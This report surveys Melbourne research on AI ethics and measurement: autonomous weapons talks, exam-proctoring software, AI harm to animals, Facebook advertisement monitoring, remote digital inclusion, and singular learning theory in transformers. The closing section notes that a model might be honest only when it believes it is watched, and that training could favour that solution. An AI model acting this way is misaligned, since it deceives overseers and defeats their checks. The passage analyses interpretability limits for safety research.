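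How far they succeed depends on the clause's legal effect. Human Rights Watch explains that experts disagree about whether it restates customary law, creates law of its own or only helps to interpret other rules. Revulsion could make a weapon unlawful only if the clause creates law of its own. Even then, lawyers would have to show that the public had made a moral judgement, and a survey that asks about "killer robots" may record little more than a reaction to the phrase.

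A treaty would avoid this uncertainty, but governments are a long way from one. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The seven included New Zealand but not Australia.

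The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop everyone else. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so the others had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Early on Saturday 21 November the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, with a group of government experts to report in 2028. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

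Some observers now want to move the talks to a forum where no country has a veto. Supporters could then write a treaty quickly, but probably without the countries that make the most advanced weapons. Such a treaty would still express the shared moral judgement that Sparrow wants to put into law, and it might discourage sales and use elsewhere.

PauseAI's volunteers in Melbourne have reason to study these talks. After more than a decade of formal discussions, campaigners against autonomous weapons still haven't secured a mandate for negotiating a binding treaty, despite having a fairly specific target and the support of the UN secretary-general and the pope. PauseAI wants a treaty on a technology with far more commercial value, and would need some of the same governments to agree.

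### Human agency in everyday life

In recent work on ordinary life, Sparrow and Gene Flenady, another Monash philosopher, argue that dealing with machines weakens human agency, roughly people's capacity to act on their own reasons and answer to one another for what they do. This worry is related to the one about war, since both involve machines replacing people.

The claim is broad, and whether it is true probably depends on what the machine replaces. If a chatbot handles an appeal against a cancelled welfare payment, the claimant may lose the chance to persuade an official who could restore it. But a claimant who uses the same chatbot to understand the rules, and then challenges the official, may gain some control. A philosopher can explain why being answerable to other people matters, but researchers would need to study people who deal with machines every day to find out whether they become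 less able to act for themselves.

### Ethics and law at CAIDE

The University of Melbourne launched CAIDE in 2020 to bring together law, computer science, philosophy and other disciplines. Its director is Jeannie Paterson, a law professor. In 2024 the centre produced 26 peer-reviewed publications, held five policy forums and taught 712 students. Teaching may be its widest influence, since many of those students will buy, build or regulate AI systems, but the number of students doesn't measure how the teaching will change what they do.

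*Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2021), an early paper by Paterson, the philosopher Simon Coghlan and the computer scientist Tim Miller, shows how the centre combines these fields. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, many universities began supervising online exams with software that watched students through their webcams and flagged possible cheating. Universities have a duty to stop cheating, which is unfair to honest students and makes degrees less trustworthy. But the software could intrude on students' homes, treat some groups unfairly and cast suspicion on innocent students.

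Coghlan, Miller and Paterson recommended that a university investigate how a product works before using it, and set up governance and review so that the university stays accountable for the results. They did not conclude that every university should ban the software. Their conclusion is more modest than Sparrow's and easier to act on, because a university can change its exams without waiting for 128 governments. The two problems still overlap. An examiner who reviews a flagged video may rely too heavily on the flag, much as Sparrow feared that a pilot would rely on a computer's choice of targets.

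Coghlan has also argued that AI ethics should consider animals. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023), Coghlan and Christine Parker, a law professor at the same university, argued that many animals are sentient, so what happens to them matters for their own sake, yet discussions of AI ethics usually consider only people. They then sorted the ways that AI could harm animals. Some harm is deliberate, whether illegal, as when poachers use drones, or legal, as on intensive farms. Other harm is unintended, as when a self-driving car hits an animal it was never trained to avoid. They also included lost benefits, where AI could have helped animals but nobody used it that way.

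The argument needs only the premise that a chicken's suffering counts for something, even if a chicken matters less than a person. Most people already accept this when they support laws against cruelty. Anyone who accepts it has to explain why an ethical review of an AI system for poultry farms should consider the farmer's privacy and ignore the birds. The argument is strong and needs no new data, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the system is good or bad for the birds. Cameras that detect illness early could reduce suffering in a shed, or they could let the farmer keep more birds in it.

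If trials showed that autonomous weapons spared surrendering soldiers more often than human troops did, the case for using them would become much stronger for anyone who mainly wants fewer wrongful deaths. Sparrow's objection that the weapons degrade the people they kill would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how many people die. Trials could show how many more people would die if armies rejected the weapons for that reason, but not whether avoiding the degradation justifies those deaths.

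## Measurement and mathematics at RMIT, Monash and the University of Melbourne

### The structure and funding of ADM+S

ADM+S, the RMIT centre on automated decision-making, opened in 2020 to make such decisions responsible, ethical and inclusive. Eight other universities take part, three in Melbourne (Monash, Swinburne and the University of Melbourne) and five in Sydney and Brisbane. RMIT's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* names Julian Thomas, a professor of media and communications, as director. Christine Parker, who wrote with Coghlan about harm to animals, leads the University of Melbourne's part.

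The centre has four research programs, on data, machines, institutions and people, and applies them to four focus areas: news and media, transport, health and social services. A project on online advertising, for example, needs computer scientists to collect the advertisements and lawyers to work out which are illegal.

UNSW (2019) reported that the federal government had promised the centre A$31.8 million over seven years, and that universities and partner organisations had promised another A$39.3 million in money and services. ADM+S says the government funding ends in 2026, while UNSW, one of the nine universities in the centre, says 2027. The Australian Research Council's grant record, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), supports 2027. The term originally ran to December 2026, but the council changed the dates to 27 August 2020 through 26 August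 2027.

The centre's grant ends in 2027, less than nine months from now, unless the council extends it. The current phase of the Australian Ad Observatory, one of the two studies below, is due to end the same year. The other, Mapping the Digital Gap, has funding from the telecommunications company Telstra until 2028.

### The Australian Ad Observatory

Facebook chooses advertisements for each user separately and keeps no full public archive of them, so a regulator can't easily find out what other people see. The Ad Observatory collects these advertisements from volunteers, as Angus, Obeid and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report*. From October 2021 volunteers could install a browser extension that copied the advertisements in their Facebook feed, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had chosen each one. They also gave anonymous details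 such as age, gender and education. Software then read any text in the advertisements' images and looked for logos.

In the year to 6 December 2022 the volunteers recorded 728,925 sightings of 279,450 different advertisements. By then 1,945 people had joined, but about a third never donated anything, apparently because Facebook gave them a version of its page that the extension couldn't read, which leaves roughly 1,300 donors. Totals for the whole first phase vary. ADM+S gives 328,107 advertisements from 1,909 participants, and Open Forum's *Why you need adblock* gives 357,849 from more than 2,000.

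The method works best when a single sighting is enough, because then it doesn't matter whether the volunteers are typical Australians. Before the 2022 federal election, the logo software detected an advertisement that carried the logos of three political parties but did not properly disclose who was behind it. Journalists at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) traced the website it promoted to a candidate for One Nation, a right-wing party. One Nation dropped the candidate, and the electoral commission investigated.

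Any estimate of how common something is depends heavily on whether the volunteers were typical. Many joined after ABC coverage, and as a group they were better educated and further to the left than the public. Nobody was under 18, and the group had too few women under 45 and too many men over 55. The extension ran only on computers, although younger people mostly use phones. One volunteer donated 25,788 advertisements, about 3.5% of the year's total. Facebook also kept changing its page to defeat advertisement blockers, and these changes disabled the extension for part of September and October 2022.

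In the alcohol study, researchers listed 263 alcohol producers and retailers and found 7,568 sightings of their advertisements, about 1% of the total. That describes what these volunteers saw on their computers, but it would be a poor guide to what a 19-year-old sees on a phone.

Angus and colleagues also concluded that a user sees the same advertisement about six times on average. This can't be right for individual advertisements, since each appeared an average of only 2.6 times across all the volunteers. The researchers had grouped the advertisements by advertiser, so the figure of six is better read as the average number of times a volunteer saw any advertisement from a given advertiser.

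The second phase is meant to fix the largest gaps. ADM+S's *Australian Ad Observatory* describes plans to collect advertisements from phones and from several platforms, and to recruit undecided voters in marginal seats. Notes on snurb.info from a 2025 conference describe a phone tool that captures advertisements but not ordinary posts. This should protect the privacy of volunteers' friends, who never agreed to take part.

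### Monash and illegal gambling advertisements

Mark Andrejevic of Monash co-leads the Ad Observatory. Andrejevic, Robbie Fordyce of Monash and César Albarrán-Torres of Swinburne used it to look for gambling advertisements, including ones that Facebook should not have accepted.

The researchers began with a broad search for words such as "pokies" (Australian slang for poker machines), "jackpot" and "win". It returned 42,693 advertisements, but some were for charity raffles or for horoscopes that promised a lottery win. They then used official registers to identify licensed gambling companies and searched for those companies by name and web address. This produced a cleaner set and also exposed impostors that used the branding of legal operators. Because illegal casinos don't appear on any register, the researchers added a second keyword search that scored each advertisement by how many gambling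 terms it contained.

The main result was four sightings of advertisements for Bitstarz, an offshore casino that can't legally operate or advertise in Australia. The images included Australian flags, and Facebook's data showed that it had delivered the advertisements to people in Australia. The advertisements also appeared to break the rules of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The ABC reported the finding on national television.

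The study also can't show that the problem is tiny, even though it recorded only four sightings among more than 700,000. Advertisers pay to reach the people most likely to respond, and an offshore casino has little reason to spend money on an older ABC reader who never gambles. A fair estimate would need volunteers who gamble heavily, and they may be reluctant to install software that records what they see. The study does establish that Facebook's automated checks let illegal advertisements through and that outsiders can catch them.

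### Mapping the Digital Gap

Many people in remote Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities have to bank and deal with the government online, because there is no local office. Without a reliable connection they can't easily check a decision about a welfare payment, let alone challenge it. Mapping the Digital Gap measures this exclusion but doesn't test any particular algorithm.

*Mapping the Digital Gap* (Featherstone, Ormond-Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 visits to 12 communities between 2022 and 2024. Local organisations employed 44 residents as co-researchers, who helped collect 2,063 surveys, in local languages where necessary. The team also conducted 350 interviews and returned the results to each community with a plan for improving its services. The study therefore reached people an online appeal for volunteers would have missed.

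The Australian Digital Inclusion Index scores people on three measures. The comparison group here is all non-Indigenous Australians.

| | Communities in the study | National comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 34.8 | 77.2 | 42.4 |
| Affordability | 59.6 | 70.6 | 11.0 |
| Digital ability | 54.5 | 73.8 | 19.3 |
| Overall | 49.6 | 73.8 | 24.2 |

The overall score is a simple average of the three, so access accounts for nearly 60% of the gap. Distance explains only part of the difference in access, because other Australians in very remote areas score 76.9, almost the same as the national figure. This suggests that a connection is usually available to those who can pay for it.

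Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who used the internet daily rose from 44% to 62%. Average household spending on phones and internet rose by $72 a month, to $271, and the share who cut back on essentials to pay for it rose from 41% to 69%. The Queenslander's *Remote television failures driving up internet costs* (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey, 98% had internet access, but monthly spending had reached $345 and 83% were cutting back. Counting internet users alone would show the improvement in access but miss the financial strain.

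The team moved to mostly new communities in 2025, so part of the change since 2024 may only reflect the different locations. Use of Starlink, a satellite internet service, rose from 4% in 2025 to 24% in 2026. That comparison is more reliable because seven of the nine communities were the same.

Twelve communities out of 1,499 can't represent every remote settlement, and scores ranged from 39.4 in Wadeye, in the Northern Territory, to 56.1 on the Torres Strait island of Erub. Leaving out Wadeye would raise a simple average by only about one point, so including it doesn't explain the 24-point gap. But the choice of communities could easily account for the 0.9-point improvement in access. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether new Wi-Fi, training or necessity got more people online.

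Telstra funds the study, sells phone and internet services in remote communities and employs one of the report's authors. These ties are a reason to read praise of Telstra's products with care. They matter less for the main findings, which include heavy spending on prepaid mobile data and are unflattering to a phone company.

Australian governments set a target of equal digital inclusion by 2026. The Productivity Commission's *Socio-economic outcome area 17* says that it isn't yet possible to estimate a path to parity. The national gap was 10.5 points in the 2025 index, and 22.8 points in very remote areas, so governments will almost certainly miss the target.

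### Singular learning theory

Some Melbourne mathematicians have tried to measure AI models using singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. Much of this work involves Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) lists Murfet at the University of Melbourne, Wei at Monash, and two of the other authors at Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Murfet left the university in early 2025 to become Timaeus's director of research, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

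A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Many different parameter settings give the same predictions, unlike in a simple statistical model, where changing any parameter changes the predictions. Statisticians call a model with this redundancy singular. The number of parameters is therefore a bad measure of how complicated the network's solution is.

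The local learning coefficient, written λ, is a better one. Suppose training has found a setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks, in the simplest case according to

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, which means there are many ways to change the parameters without doing much damage. The solution is then simple, in the sense that it takes little information to specify.

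Two examples with a single parameter w make this concrete:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

For ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second valley is ten times as wide, although both models have one parameter. In an ordinary model with d parameters, each parameter contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2. Directions that the data do not constrain lower λ.

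Nobody can measure a volume in a billion dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained setting and take many small random steps, which favour low loss and feel a pull back towards the start. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss − starting loss), with β = 1/log n

n is the number of training examples. Without the pull, the average extra loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

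Lau and colleagues tested the estimates on a special type of network for which theory gives the correct value, and found them accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained an image classifier in several ways. Larger training steps and smaller batches of data gave a lower λ and better accuracy on new images, even when the training loss was almost zero in every case.

### Stages of learning in transformers

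The theory also offers a reason why a network might learn in stages. Bayesian inference, the idealised form of learning that it describes, favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

A more complicated solution is favoured only if it reduces the loss enough to offset its higher λ. If its λ is higher by 10, it must reduce the loss by about 0.069 with 1,000 examples, but by only 0.00014 with a million. A learner should therefore start with simple solutions and move to complicated ones as the number of examples grows. Developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference, so researchers had to test this prediction on real networks.

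Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, including Wei and Murfet, estimated λ throughout the training of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and used its changes to divide training into stages. The stages matched changes in what the models could do. A small language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. This approach is called developmental interpretability, and it was the subject of one of the more popular sessions at Melbourne's 2023 unconference.

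Later researchers have refined the method and applied it more widely. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapted the coefficient to study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) followed models as they learned to sort lists, a task simple enough for people to check what the model is doing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied the theory to much larger language models and tried to connect it with research that traces which components carry out a computation.

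None of this work has yet shown that a model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have mostly detected the stages after training and then matched them to events they already knew about. Nobody has demonstrated that the coefficient can predict a change. This seriously limits its use for safety, because a warning is most useful before a model acquires a dangerous ability.

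A deeper problem is that λ measures how complicated a solution is, not what it does. An honest model and one that is honest only when it thinks someone is watching could have the same training loss. The theory predicts that learning will favour whichever has the lower λ, which may not be the honest one. Interpretations of a large language model are also hard to check, because nobody has an independent description of its mechanisms to compare them with.

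Murfet and Timaeus don't seem to have replied publicly to the review, which is only weeks old. *Patterning* (2026) suggests one possible answer. It uses the same theory to connect a model's training data to its internal structure, and treats the coefficient as a target as well as a measurement. If developers could choose data that made the honest solution simpler, they wouldn't need to wait for a warning. They would still have to know which internal structure corresponds to honesty, and they can't learn that from the coefficient.
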